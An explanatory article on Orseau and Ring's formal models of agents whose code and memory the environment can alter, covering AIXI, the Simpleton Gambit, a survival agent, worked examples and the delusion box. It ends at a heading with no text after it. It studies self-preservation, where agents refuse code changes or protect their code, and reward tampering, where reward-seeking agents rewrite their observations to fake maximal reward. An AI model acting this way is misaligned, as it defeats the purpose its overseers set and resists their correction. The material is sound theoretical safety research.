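# Agents whose code the environment can alter or destroy

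## What changes when an agent's code is part of its environment?

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that receives information and chooses actions in response, and the environment is everything the agent interacts with. Most formal accounts of ideal agents assume that the program runs outside the environment and exchanges signals with it, but that nothing in the environment can alter the program. Real programs can be altered because they are stored in the memory of machines that engineers can patch, accidents can damage and intruders can break into.

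In 2011 and 2012, the computer scientists Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed this protection from the theory. They took the standard mathematical model of an ideal agent, moved its code into the environment, and asked how agents with different aims would behave. They found that behavior depends heavily on the aim. For instance, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) argues that an agent built to collect reward can, under reasonable circumstances, behave exactly like an agent built only to survive.

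### The universal agent

At each time step in the model, the agent outputs an action $a$ and the environment returns an observation $o$. In an example from Hutter (2012), *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a robot's action might be a limb movement and its observation a camera image. The history $h$ is the sequence of all actions and observations so far, and $|h|$ is its length.

The agent does not know which environment it faces, so Ring and Orseau treat every candidate environment as a computer program $q$ that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations. A program is consistent with the history $h$ if, given the actions in $h$, it prints exactly the observations in $h$. A prior $\rho$ gives each program a weight before any evidence, and $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the programs consistent with $h$. After a further action $a$, the probability of observing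 $o$, written $\rho(o \mid ha)$, is the share of this remaining weight belonging to programs that print $o$ next.

Two functions complete the agent. The utility function $u$ assigns a number to every history and so states what the agent is after. The horizon function $w(t,k)$ says how much the utility at step $k$ counts for an agent that is deciding at step $t$. A universal agent combines all this in three lines:

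$$a := \arg\max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

$$v_t(ha) := \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) := w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

In the top line, the agent takes the action with the highest value, with $t = |h|+1$ at the time of decision. In the middle line, an action's value is the average value of the histories it might lead to, weighted by the probability of each observation. In the bottom line, a history's value is its utility times the horizon weight for that step, plus the value of the best action available from there. Since the middle and bottom lines are defined in terms of each other, the calculation covers every possible future, alternating between observations and the agent's best actions. The subscript $t$ stays fixed throughout because the weights are those for the time at which the agent decides.

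Suppose an agent has two buttons, left and right, and only two environments remain in play. The first has weight 0.75 and gives a reward of 1 for each press of left and nothing for right. The second has weight 0.25 and gives a reward of 1 for each press of right and nothing for left. Utility is reward, and the next two steps count equally. Either press reveals which environment is the true one, so the agent can get a reward of 1 at the second step. Pressing left first is therefore worth 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, and pressing right first is worth 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so the agent presses left. Both totals include the benefit of learning which environment is true, even though nothing in the three lines refers to learning.

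AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the universal agent with particular choices filled in. Its utility is reward, and its prior gives each program the weight $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length in bits, so that one extra bit halves the weight. Simple worlds start out more probable than complicated ones. Hutter writes the whole agent as one formula, which in the notation above becomes:

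$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{o_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\Big(\sum_{i=t}^{m} r_i\Big)\,\xi(h_m)$$

Here $t$ is the current step, $m$ is the last step that counts, and $r_i$ is the reward contained in observation $o_i$. The alternating maxima and sums are the recursion written out in full. The history $h_m$ covers the past and an imagined future, from the first step to step $m$, and $\xi(h_m)$ sums the weights $2^{-|q|}$ of the programs $q$ consistent with that history.

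*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Orseau, explains the sense in which AIXI is optimal. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments under this prior, though another agent may do better in a given environment. Nobody can run AIXI, because it is only limit-computable. A computer can approach its choices by successive approximation, but there is no general way to tell when it has reached them. Ring and Orseau do not require their agents to be computable either. They argue that only an incomputable agent can be guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and that this guarantee is useful for studying the limits of computable agents.

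### Four objectives

The recursion does not specify the agent's goal. Ring and Orseau specify it in four ways, giving four agents that differ only in $u$ and $w$.

The reward-seeking (or reinforcement-learning) agent reads each observation as a pair, $o_t = \langle \tilde{o}_t, r_t \rangle$, where $r_t$ is a reward between 0 and 1 and $\tilde{o}_t$ is other information. Its utility is the latest reward, $u(h) = r_{|h|}$. Its horizon is $w(t,k) = 1$ if $k - t \le m$ and 0 otherwise, for some constant $m$, so it weighs rewards equally inside a window that moves forward with time.

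The goal-seeking agent has $u(h) = g(o_1, \dots, o_{|h|})$, which is 1 at the step when it reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. It can reach the goal at most once. With $w(t,k) = 2^{t-k}$, each step of delay halves the value of success. Because $g$ depends only on observations, an agent that arranges to receive the right observations has reached its goal by this measure, whatever the state of the world.

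For the prediction-seeking agent, $u(h) = 1$ if its latest forecast came true and 0 if not. The forecast is the most probable observation under the prior, $\hat{o}_t = \arg\max_{o} \rho(o \mid h)$. The horizon is the same moving window as for the reward-seeking agent.

The knowledge-seeking agent has $u(h) = -\rho(h)$. Since $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the environments not yet ruled out, the agent does best by ruling out as many as it can. Its horizon is $w(t,k) = 1$ if $k - t = m$ and 0 otherwise, so it cares only about what it will know $m$ steps ahead. The utility $-\rho(h)$ breaks the rule that utilities lie between 0 and 1. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses $1-\rho$ instead, which ranks histories in the same order. The agent would have no preference between the two buttons above, because pressing either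 one reveals the true environment.

### Why AIXI cannot die

The $\max_a$ at the end of the recursion is a problem when the environment can alter or destroy the agent's code, because it assumes that the same agent will still be there to pick the best action at every later step, whatever has happened in between. The final step $m$ in Hutter's formula only marks where the planning stops, and the agent is still assumed to choose equally well at every step up to that point.

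Suppose that pressing left first on the two-button machine triggers a fault, which replaces the agent's program with one that always presses right. Starting with left now earns a total of exactly 1 in either environment, because the reward comes on the first press if left is the rewarded button and on the second if right is. Starting with right is still worth 1.25, so it is now the better choice. But a recursion over the same two environments still gives left a value of 1.75, so the agent presses left and loses its program.

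Ring and Orseau call an agent immortal when its program runs on a device outside the environment, so no event in the environment can change the program. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) add that such an agent's computing resources are also independent of the world. They warn that an agent which does not recognise that something might alter its computing device or memory "may tend toward highly risky behaviors".

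Hutter himself now describes AIXI in much the same way. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's doctrine that mind and body are separate substances. They also mention the common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) develops the comparison through two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can treat himself as an unchanging atom, while Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve and is made of the same pieces as everything else in it.

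AIXI also faces a technical obstacle, because it is incomputable and its hypotheses are all computable environments. Genewein and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot consider itself as embedded in any of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that in a world with two such agents, where the environment might be running AIXI too, the true environment may not be among those that AIXI considers. Orseau and Ring give the example that people might one day update an agent's code to make it more efficient or to fit it with new sensors. AIXI cannot predict such an update, even in principle.

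The traditional framework can represent the destruction of an agent's body, as Orseau explained in a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. If an anvil is about to fall on a robot, a traditional agent can foresee that it will receive no more information or reward after the impact and that its actions will have no effect, provided its model counts the robot's sensors and limbs as part of the environment. The agent can also plan to avoid this. But the framework leaves out damage to the process that chooses the actions. Orseau considers the old model quite safe as long as one can assume that the skull never breaks, the brain never ages, and no drug, heat or magnetic field affects it. If any of these assumptions fails, the agent may come to compute differently from the way it assumes it will.

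### Changes an agent chooses and changes it suffers

An agent's code can change because the agent chose the change or because something else caused it, and the two cases need different mathematics.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues define self-modification that an agent chooses. In their model each action has two parts, $a_t = (\check{a}_t, \pi_{t+1})$, where $\check{a}_t$ acts on the world and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy the agent will follow from the next step on. The agent can leave itself unchanged by choosing its current policy again. In a variant, the action selects the next utility function instead. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, so a program that changes its responses as evidence comes in is still following one policy, and ordinary learning does not count as modification. They conclude that the power to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent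 foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function.

That conclusion applies only to changes the agent itself decides on. When a modification is imposed, the environment determines the next code, and the agent can at most propose a successor. The agent can still influence the outcome through ordinary actions, such as hiding or avoiding danger, so one can ask whether it would protect its code. The distinction between self-modification and imposed modification is not perfectly sharp. Everitt and colleagues count a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer as a case of self-modification, because the rover's action led to the damage, but it also looks like a modification imposed by the environment. Orseau and Ring describe a different borderline case, the Gödel machine, which is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself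 only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Outsiders could submit new code with a proof, and the machine could check the proof and adopt the code, which amounts to a restricted form of change from outside.

Imposed changes can also be either accidental or deliberate. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) distinguishes accidental changes to memory, such as amnesia after a car crash, from adversarial ones, in which another agent alters the memory for its own purposes. Its human examples of adversarial changes are hypnosis, suggestion and drugs. The paper makes this distinction for memory, but it applies equally to code. Unlike an accident, an adversary may look for weak spots and try to avoid detection.

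### How the protection came off, step by step

Orseau was then at AgroParisTech and Ring at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano. They removed the agent's protection piece by piece in two pairs of papers.

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) was the first step. In its setup, the environment could read the agent's code, but only the agent could change it. Orseau and Ring used a test called the Simpleton Gambit to examine whether each of the four agents would choose to modify itself to its own detriment. This setup introduced mortality into the theory, because an agent could now change its code so that it no longer pursued its utility function.

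Even if the environment can only read an agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment. Orseau and Ring gave the reason a year later. Once the environment contains the agent's code, then for any agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1.

In their companion paper on delusion and survival, presented at the Artificial General Intelligence conference in Mountain View in August 2011, Ring and Orseau added a delusion box, which lets the agent rewrite its observations before they arrive. They also allowed the environment to write the agent's code as well as read it. At every step, the environment returns the code that will run next. That code still runs on an infinitely fast device outside the environment.

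The second pair of papers appeared at the same conference series, in Oxford in December 2012. In the paper on memory, Orseau and Ring again made the agent's code unalterable but let the environment alter its stored history, to study that problem by itself. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* then let the environment alter both code and memory, and in its last step removed the outside device that ran the agent, so that the environment also computes the agent.

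| Model | What can change the code | What can change the memory | What runs the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional agent, such as AIXI | Nothing | Nothing | A device outside the environment |
| Readable code (2011) | The agent | Nothing | A device outside the environment |
| Writable code (2011) | The agent and the environment | Nothing | A device outside the environment |
| Writable memory (2012) | Nothing | The environment | A device outside the environment |
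| Writable code and memory (2012) | The agent and the environment | The environment | A device outside the environment |
| Full embedding (2012) | The environment, which includes the agent | The environment | The environment |

The work won the Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize in 2011 and the Kurzweil Award for Best Idea in 2012. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the fully embedded model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes too little.

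Orseau had already addressed a similar complaint in his 2013 interview with Muehlhauser. He said he wanted a framework closer to the real world, and that if it was hard to work with, this was because the real world is too. He conceded that the matter was probably not very relevant to applied machine learning. His practical concern was future machines with general intelligence. He said that source code is even easier to tamper with than a human brain, and he expected such machines to face "a gigantic number of cracking and modification attempts". He therefore argued that both the designers and the machines should know that attackers can reach the machines' code and memory. He thought hiding them would only delay the attackers.

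## How is an agent that its environment can rewrite modelled?

In 2011, Orseau and Ring published two models of an agent, one with code that the environment can only read and one with code that it can also write. The models have almost the same main equation but differ in where the agent's next code comes from. The read-only model appears in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, a paper in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence*.

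### Code and executor

No real machine could run a universal agent, yet an agent that can change its code needs code that exists somewhere as an ordinary text. Orseau and Ring resolved this by splitting the agent into two parts. The code $c$ is a finite program, which they expect to be no longer than some tens of kilobytes. The executor $E$ is an imaginary device that completes any computation instantly, even an infinite one. At each step it runs the current code on the history:

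$$\langle a_t, c_t \rangle := E(c_{t-1}, h)$$

The output pairs an action with the code that the executor will run at the next step. If the current code never finishes or produces no valid output, the executor takes a default action and leaves the code unchanged.

The agent starts with a code $c_0$ that contains the universal agent's recursion with one alteration. An agent that can change its code cannot count on its successor to choose the best action, so the new recursion adds the value of whatever the next code would actually do:

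$$v_t(h, \langle a, c \rangle) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[\, w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t(h', c(h')) \,\big], \qquad h' = hao$$

Here $h'$ is the history after the action and observation, and $c(h')$ is the output of code $c$ on that history. The agent compares every possible pair of action and next code and chooses the one with the highest value.

As long as the environment cannot see the agent's code, the agent gains little from being able to change it. Orseau and Ring argue that it may never need to change $c_0$. If some very simple program would do better than the agent's usual behaviour, the agent can imitate that program one action at a time and stop when the evidence no longer favours it. If the agent rewrote itself as that program, it would lose the option to stop and gain nothing.

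The argument assumes an executor that never makes a mistake. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed that the option to self-modify is no longer harmless when an agent's rationality is bounded. The agent's performance may deteriorate exponentially, and an initially aligned agent may gradually become misaligned.

Imitation also stops working when the environment can read the code, because the environment can then reward a simple program and give nothing to a clever program that behaves like one. Orseau and Ring change the formalism here only by making $c$ part of the action that the environment receives.

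### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring introduce the problem with a story in which a famous scientist, whom you trust completely, offers you an operation. It will make you happy for ever, or all-knowing, or immortal, but it will also make you "as intelligent as a stone", and there is a small chance that it will go wrong. They call this offer the Simpleton Gambit. In the formal version, the agent has to replace its code with a simpleton, a program that takes action 0 at every step and always names itself as its successor. In exchange, the environment promises maximal utility from then on. If the promise is false, the simpleton can do nothing about it. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on the gambit, an agent that accepts a false offer may be left with a very low payoff.

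For the reward-seeking agent, Orseau and Ring calculate when the offer is good enough. Let $q_A$ be the environment in which the offer is genuine. It pays 1 per step to a simpleton and an average of $\bar r$ per step to an agent that declines. Let $p$ be the share of the agent's remaining weight that belongs to $q_A$. Over a window of $m$ steps, accepting is worth at least $pm$, even if every other environment pays a simpleton nothing. Declining is worth at most $(1-p)m + p\bar r m$, which supposes that every other environment pays the full reward. The agent therefore accepts whenever

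$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 accepts once it is more than two-thirds sure that the offer is genuine. At an average of 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure. These are worst-case figures, and the agent may well accept on weaker evidence. If the other environments also give an average reward of 0.5 to an agent that declines, it only needs to be more than 50% sure.

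The goal-seeking agent accepts self-modification for some goals. Orseau and Ring imagine an environment in which the agent can reach its goal only by modifying itself. The agent tries other routes first, and each failure rules out the environments in which that route would have worked. Once the environments that require self-modification hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent modifies itself.

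They reach a similar conclusion for the knowledge-seeking agent, using an environment that produces highly complex observations if the agent accepts the modification and very simple ones if it declines. An agent that keeps declining soon has almost nothing left to learn except by accepting, so it eventually accepts. It doesn't need its intelligence to gain this knowledge, because the environment supplies the complex observations in response to the changed code.

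Orseau and Ring could not settle whether the prediction-seeking agent would accept the gambit. Their test environment is easy to predict after the modification and hard to predict otherwise, so an agent that already knew this would accept at once. But an agent that has to learn about its environment makes a limited number of errors even without the modification, roughly $-\log \rho(q)$ in an environment $q$. Under AIXI's prior, this is about one error per bit of the environment's program. By the time the agent knows enough to recognise the gambit, it may already predict well enough not to need it.

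The paper also introduces the survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its code is still the original, $c_0$, and 0 otherwise. It always refuses offers. When nothing else can change its code, it can score 1 at every step by continuing to name $c_0$ as its successor, and no offer can improve on that.

Each acceptance of the gambit shows only that some environment could push that kind of agent into becoming a simpleton, and Orseau and Ring designed the environments for that purpose. The survival agent's refusal is a stronger result because it holds in every environment, though it follows almost directly from the definition of the agent's utility. According to the Alignment Forum's entry, a utility-maximising agent would accept the gambit, but that is true only of agents whose utility the environment can provide to a simpleton. Orseau and Ring's impression was that sufficiently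 complex agents accept, and that agents with simpler behaviour, such as the predictor and the survival agent, are harder to pressure. Five cases, one of them undecided, are weak evidence for this.

The gambit also makes the usual test of a learning agent unreliable. Hutter's test compares the learner with an informed agent that knows the true environment and has the same history. The learner passes if the fraction of steps at which it chooses worse than the informed agent tends to zero. If the learner turns itself into a simpleton on the first step, the informed agent must do the same to share its history. Both then take action 0 forever, so the learner passes without having learned anything.

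Orseau and Ring tried a stricter comparison, in which the informed agent takes the same actions but keeps its code, so the learner is judged on all the consequences of its modification. No reward-seeking agent can pass this test in every environment that offers the gambit at each step, because an agent that never accepts does badly where the offer is genuine, and one that ever accepts may do badly where it is a trick. They found no definition of optimality without problems.

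### Equation 4

In the read-only model, an agent loses its original code only by giving it up. Ring and Orseau removed this last safeguard in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The agent's action now has three parts and its observation two:

$$a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t, c'_t \rangle, \qquad o_t = \langle o''_t, c_t \rangle$$

The first part of the action, $d_t$, is the program the delusion box uses to rewrite observations. The second part, $a^e_t$, is an ordinary action on the world, such as pressing a button. The third, $c'_t$, is the code the agent proposes to run next. The environment returns an ordinary observation, $o''_t$, and the code that will run next, $c_t$. This may be the proposed code, the agent's old code, or something else.

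The starting code $c_0$ chooses among these compound actions with the paper's fourth equation:

$$c_0(h) = \arg\max_{a}\, v_{|h|+1}(h, a)$$

$$v_t(h, a) = \sum_{o = \langle o'', c \rangle} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[\, w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t(h', c(h')) \,\big], \qquad h' = hao$$

In the top line of equation 4, the executor takes the compound action with the highest value. The bottom line gives that value and is almost the same as in the read-only model, except that the agent receives $c$ as part of the observation instead of choosing it as part of its action. The sum therefore runs over every code that the environment might return. The factor $\rho(o \mid ha)$ is the probability of a particular observation together with a particular code, so the agent can hold beliefs about what will happen to its own program just as it can about the weather.

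Inside the square brackets, the first term is the utility of the new history multiplied by its horizon weight, as in the traditional recursion. The second term is the value of everything that follows. The agent calculates it by working out which action the returned code would take given the new history, $c(h')$, and valuing that action. If the returned code is a simpleton, $c(h')$ is the same fixed action for every $h'$, so the agent counts only the value of that action.

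If the environment is certain to leave the code alone, $c(h')$ is the choice that the original code would make at the next step, and Equation 4 is close to the traditional recursion. They differ slightly because the horizon moves, so the choice that is best as seen from the next step may not be best as seen from now. Equation 4 accounts for this by using the choice the agent will actually make, and it therefore ranks the two buttons correctly on the faulty two-button machine.

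The model still protects the agent in two ways. The executor is outside the environment, so it runs whatever code the environment returns, instantly and without errors. The executor also supplies the complete and accurate history, so an agent whose code disappears and later returns has a full record of what happened while it was gone.

### Which utility function does the scoring?

When the environment returns a different code, that code may pursue a different aim, or none. Equation 4 uses the returned code to predict behaviour but still uses the original $u$, $w$ and $\rho$ to value the results.

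A game from the comments on Heinisch's post *Universal agents and utility functions* shows why both halves matter. An agent sends two letters. By its original utility function, the sequence AA is worth 10, AB is worth −1, BA is worth 0 and BB is worth 1. After the first letter, a program rewrites the stored utilities so that AA is worth −1 and AB is worth 10, leaving the other two unchanged. An agent that ignores the rewriting sends A, expecting to send A again and get 10. But the rewritten agent prefers AB, so it sends B, and the outcome is worth −1 by the original utilities. An agent that reasons as in equation 4 foresees this and starts with B, knowing that its rewritten self will also send B, and gets 1.

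Heinisch considers other ways of scoring. In her version of the Simpleton Gambit, the deal also changes the agent's utility function to one under which the simpleton's existence is maximally good. An agent that adds up its utility at each step, using the function it has at that step, accepts if the later gain outweighs the loss under its present function. An agent that scores everything by its final utility function always accepts. One commenter proposed an agent that predicts its later choices using its later utility functions but judges them by its current one, and argued that this agent would refuse. Equation 4 uses this rule, which is also Everitt and colleagues' condition for harmless self-modification.

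The reward-seeking agent also uses this rule, but it accepts Orseau and Ring's gambit because their environment actually delivers the reward. Under the agent's current utility function, a simpleton that receives 1 at every step is a good outcome. Heinisch's deal offers only a new standard for judging the outcome good, which has no value under the current function.

### A worked example

For example, a reward-seeking agent might choose between a safe and a risky action at each step. The safe action gives a reward of 0.8. The risky action gives a reward of 1, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 10% chance that the environment replaces the agent's code with a simpleton, which always takes the same action and gets a reward of 0. The agent knows these odds.

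Equation 4 gives the value of a run of risky actions, calculated backwards from the last step. With one step left, the risky action is worth 1. With two steps left, it is worth 1.9, because the agent earns 1 now and has a 90% chance of earning another 1, with a 10% chance of becoming a simpleton that earns nothing. With three steps left, the value is 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71. Three safe steps are worth 2.4, so over three steps, always taking the risk is better than never taking it.

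Over $n$ steps, the risky plan is worth $10(1 - 0.9^n)$, which never exceeds 10, while the safe plan is worth $0.8n$, which grows without limit. The risky plan is worth more for up to five steps, and the safe plan is worth more from six steps onward. Over ten steps, the risky plan is worth 6.51 and the safe plan 8.

The traditional recursion leaves out the chance of replacement and gives ten risky steps a value of 10. An agent that relies on it takes the risk because it expects to gain 2 more than from the safe plan, but on average it gains 1.49 less.

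But an agent that uses equation 4 chooses again at every step, so it can mix the two actions. The risky action gains 0.2 immediately but puts at risk a tenth of what the original code would later earn, so it is worth taking only if those later earnings are less than 2. They are at most 1.9 if two steps follow the current one, and at least 2.4 if three do. If the task has a fixed end, the best plan is to take the safe action until three steps remain and the risky action from then on.

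| Steps remaining | Always safe | Always risky | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 3.44 | 3.51 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 4.10 | 4.31 |
| 6 | 4.80 | 4.69 | 5.11 |
| 10 | 8.00 | 6.51 | 8.31 |

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent counts rewards over a window that moves forward with time, so it has no fixed end point. If the window covers four steps or more, the agent never has only three steps left, and it always avoids the risk. If the window covers three steps or fewer, it takes the risk every time, and a simpleton replaces it after ten steps on average. The agent's utility function doesn't refer to its code, and whether it protects the code depends here on how far ahead it counts rewards.

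### The survival agent

The survival agent values its code directly. In the read-and-write model, its utility at step $t$ is 1 if the environment returns the original code, $c_t = c_0$, and 0 otherwise. Its horizon is the same moving window as the reward-seeking agent's. It ignores the payments in the example above, so a safe step is worth 1 and a risky step 0.9, and a risky step also lowers the expected utility of every later step. Over ten steps, always playing safe is worth 10 and always taking the risk is worth 5.86. The agent would never take the risk, even at the last step, however large the reward.

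In the read-only model, the survival agent could keep its code $c_0$ by proposing it. Once the environment can write the code, proposing $c_0$ no longer guarantees that the environment will return it, and the agent no longer always refuses to change. Suppose the environment will permanently erase any agent that does not agree to run some other program for one step, after which it restores the original. Over ten steps, agreeing is worth 9 and refusing is worth 0, so the survival agent agrees.

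Ring and Orseau point out that a survival agent benefits from exploring as long as it can do so safely, because the better it understands its environment, the better it can plan to avoid danger. In some environments, however, the agent will stop exploring (their Statement 5).

The proof uses the fact that an environment which controls the code can use it to punish. The agent has no reward signal, but it loses utility whenever its code is missing. Ring and Orseau describe an environment $q_A$ that leaves the code alone if the agent takes action 1. If the agent takes action 0, $q_A$ deletes the code for one step and then puts it back:

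$$o_t = \begin{cases} \langle 0, 0 \rangle & \text{if } a^e_t = 0 \text{ and } c_{t-1} = c_0 \\ \langle 0, c_0 \rangle & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first entry in each pair is the ordinary observation, which is always 0. The second is the code, where 0 means there is no program.

Ring and Orseau only sketch the rest of the argument. It can go as follows for an agent with a window of $n$ steps, where $p$ is again the share of the remaining weight that belongs to $q_A$.

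1. In $q_A$, each use of action 0 costs exactly one step of utility. The agent scores 0 at the step when its code disappears. At the next step $c_{t-1}$ is no longer $c_0$, so the second case applies and the original code returns.
2. Action 0 is worth at most $n - p$. In $q_A$ the agent can score no more than $n - 1$ after taking it, and in the other environments it can score no more than $n$.
3. Action 1 is worth at least $pn$. If the agent keeps taking it in $q_A$, the code stays in place and the agent scores 1 at all $n$ steps. In the other environments it cannot score less than 0.
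4. The agent therefore takes action 1 whenever $pn > n - p$, which is the same as $p > n/(n+1)$.
5. If $q_A$ is the true environment, the agent then observes $\langle 0, c_0 \rangle$, exactly as $q_A$ predicts. This observation may rule out other environments but cannot rule out $q_A$, so $p$ does not fall. The inequality in step 4 still holds at the next step, and at every step after that, and the agent never takes action 0 again.

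With a window of ten steps, the agent stops trying action 0 once it is about 91% sure of $q_A$. At 95%, for instance, action 1 is worth at least 9.5 and action 0 at most 9.05. With a window of 1,000 steps, the threshold rises to 99.9%, because an agent that looks further ahead has more to gain if action 0 is useful. Like the figures for the gambit, these thresholds are worst cases, so the agent may stop sooner.

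The argument assumes that the agent's prior and experience have raised $p$ to the threshold. Ring and Orseau took this style of proof from earlier work on AIXI. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau (2010) proved that AIXI can sometimes be only suboptimal in a certain sense, and extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any prior fixed in advance. The survival agent has the same weakness, except that it loses its code instead of reward.

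### What the agent may never find out

Once the agent stops taking action 0, it has no way to learn that the action's results have changed. A second environment could behave exactly like $q_A$ until the agent takes action 0 for the last time, and then stop punishing that action. As long as action 1 has the same results in both environments, the agent has the same history in both, makes the same choices, and never discovers that the punishment has ended.

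The agent may need the missing knowledge to survive. Suppose that after the change, action 0 stores a backup copy of the code in a safe place instead of deleting anything. Much later, an accident destroys the original, and only an agent with a backup can be restored. Trying action 0 once more would have saved the survival agent, but it never does so because it calculates that the loss would outweigh the gain.

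The agent correctly calculates that action 1 is the better choice at each step, given the weights it assigns to the possible environments. But its choices keep it from receiving the evidence that would change those weights. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes this as a general problem for AIXI. AIXI does not explore enough when it acts on a universal prior, so it keeps the prior's bias indefinitely and can malfunction seriously if the prior is bad.

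The remedies proposed there are to add a separate exploration component to the agent or to make it optimistic about what it has not tried. A survival agent in $q_A$ would lose one step of utility with each extra try, a small loss if the try might reveal a backup. But the agent can't be sure in advance that the environment will restore its code.

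## Which objectives lead an agent to protect its code?

The survival agent protects its code because its utility function refers to that code. The other agents' utility functions do not, so they protect their code only if losing it would reduce their utility indirectly. Ring and Orseau worked out when this happens for agents that can also tamper with their observations. Tampering matters because it can give some agents maximum utility for as long as they keep their code.

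### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau begin with a familiar problem with writing utility functions. A designer who wants a robot to explore might reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, but the robot will soon discover that it can do both by turning in circles. An intelligent agent could find more direct shortcuts, because it would control much of its surroundings, including the equipment that delivers its observations. The delusion box represents any shortcut of this kind.

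To model it, Ring and Orseau split the environment in two. The inner environment is the world proper, and it produces an observation $o^e_t$ at each step. This passes through the box, which applies a function $d_t$ and hands the result to the agent:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The agent writes $d_t$ as one part of its action and uses the other part, $a^e_t$, to act on the inner environment. Initially, the function leaves every observation unchanged. The inner environment cannot read $d_t$, so it cannot penalize the agent for tampering.

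The agent does not know at first that its actions have these two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to be as confident that a box exists as their argument requires. They begin with agents whose code nothing can alter, so these agents risk nothing by using the box.

### Who uses the box?

A reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the existence of a box, and let $\bar r$ be its average reward without using one. By the same worst-case reasoning as for the Simpleton Gambit, trying the box is worth at least $p$ per step, and not trying it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

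$$p > p\bar r + (1 - p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds, as it was for the gambit. But the box is much safer, because the agent keeps its code and can reprogram the box at the next step. It can also program the box and act on the world in the same step. If the program has no effect in worlds without a box, the agent gains by trying it at any probability above zero.

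*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis that presents software for running small approximations of AIXI, demonstrates the same temptation. The agent moves around a grid in which a dispenser gives a reward of 100. One tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every observation carries a reward of about $10^{16}$. The thesis argues that going to that tile is, almost by definition, the rational choice for an agent that maximises reward.

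The goal-seeking agent can program the box to produce the observations that count as success. Let $n$ be the length of the shortest series of observations that counts as reaching the goal, and $l$ the number of actions needed to reach it without the box. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so faking is worth at least $p \cdot 2^{-n}$ and the honest route at most $2^{-l}$. The agent will therefore use the box if $p > 2^{n-l}$. If the honest route takes ten steps and faking takes three, this threshold is $1/128$, or less than 1%. If both take the same number of steps, the threshold is 1, and the argument gives the agent no reason to cheat. Everitt and colleagues point out that a utility function can also take the agent's actions into account, which can prevent such self-delusion.

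The prediction-seeking agent makes about $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors before it has learned an environment $q$ with prior weight $\rho(q)$. It needs fewer errors to learn that its world contains some delusion box than to learn exactly which world it is in, because the worlds with boxes together have more prior weight than any one of them. Suppose the worlds with boxes have total weight $1/8$ and the true world has weight $2^{-1000}$. The agent then needs about three errors to become convinced that there is a box, and about a thousand to learn the true world. Once worlds with a box have more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output a predictable sequence and so avoids nearly all further errors.

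The knowledge-seeking agent does best by minimizing $\rho(h)$, the total weight of the environments it has not ruled out. Observations that it writes itself can at best rule out the worlds that have no box, so $\rho(h)$ cannot fall below the combined weight of the worlds that have one, however long the agent uses the box. Observations from the inner environment can keep reducing $\rho(h)$ towards the weight of the true world alone. In his 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau gave the intuition that an agent cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment because it already knows what it would introduce. He was not certain, but he thought that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial objective that an agent cannot satisfy by faking.

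Ring and Orseau's claim about the knowledge-seeking agent (Statement 4) concerns an optimal agent, which correctly foresees what each action will reveal. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly, but the claim does not cover one. They also claim only that the agent will not use the box consistently. A learning agent might well program it a few times to find out what it does.

The reward-seeking agent needs to change only the reward, so it can leave the rest of each observation intact and still perceive the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace the whole observation, so they can no longer perceive the world. Ring and Orseau compare this self-deception to human drug use, and they think the comparison fits the latter two agents better because the reward-seeking agent can still reason and receive information.

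### The reward-seeking agent as a survival agent

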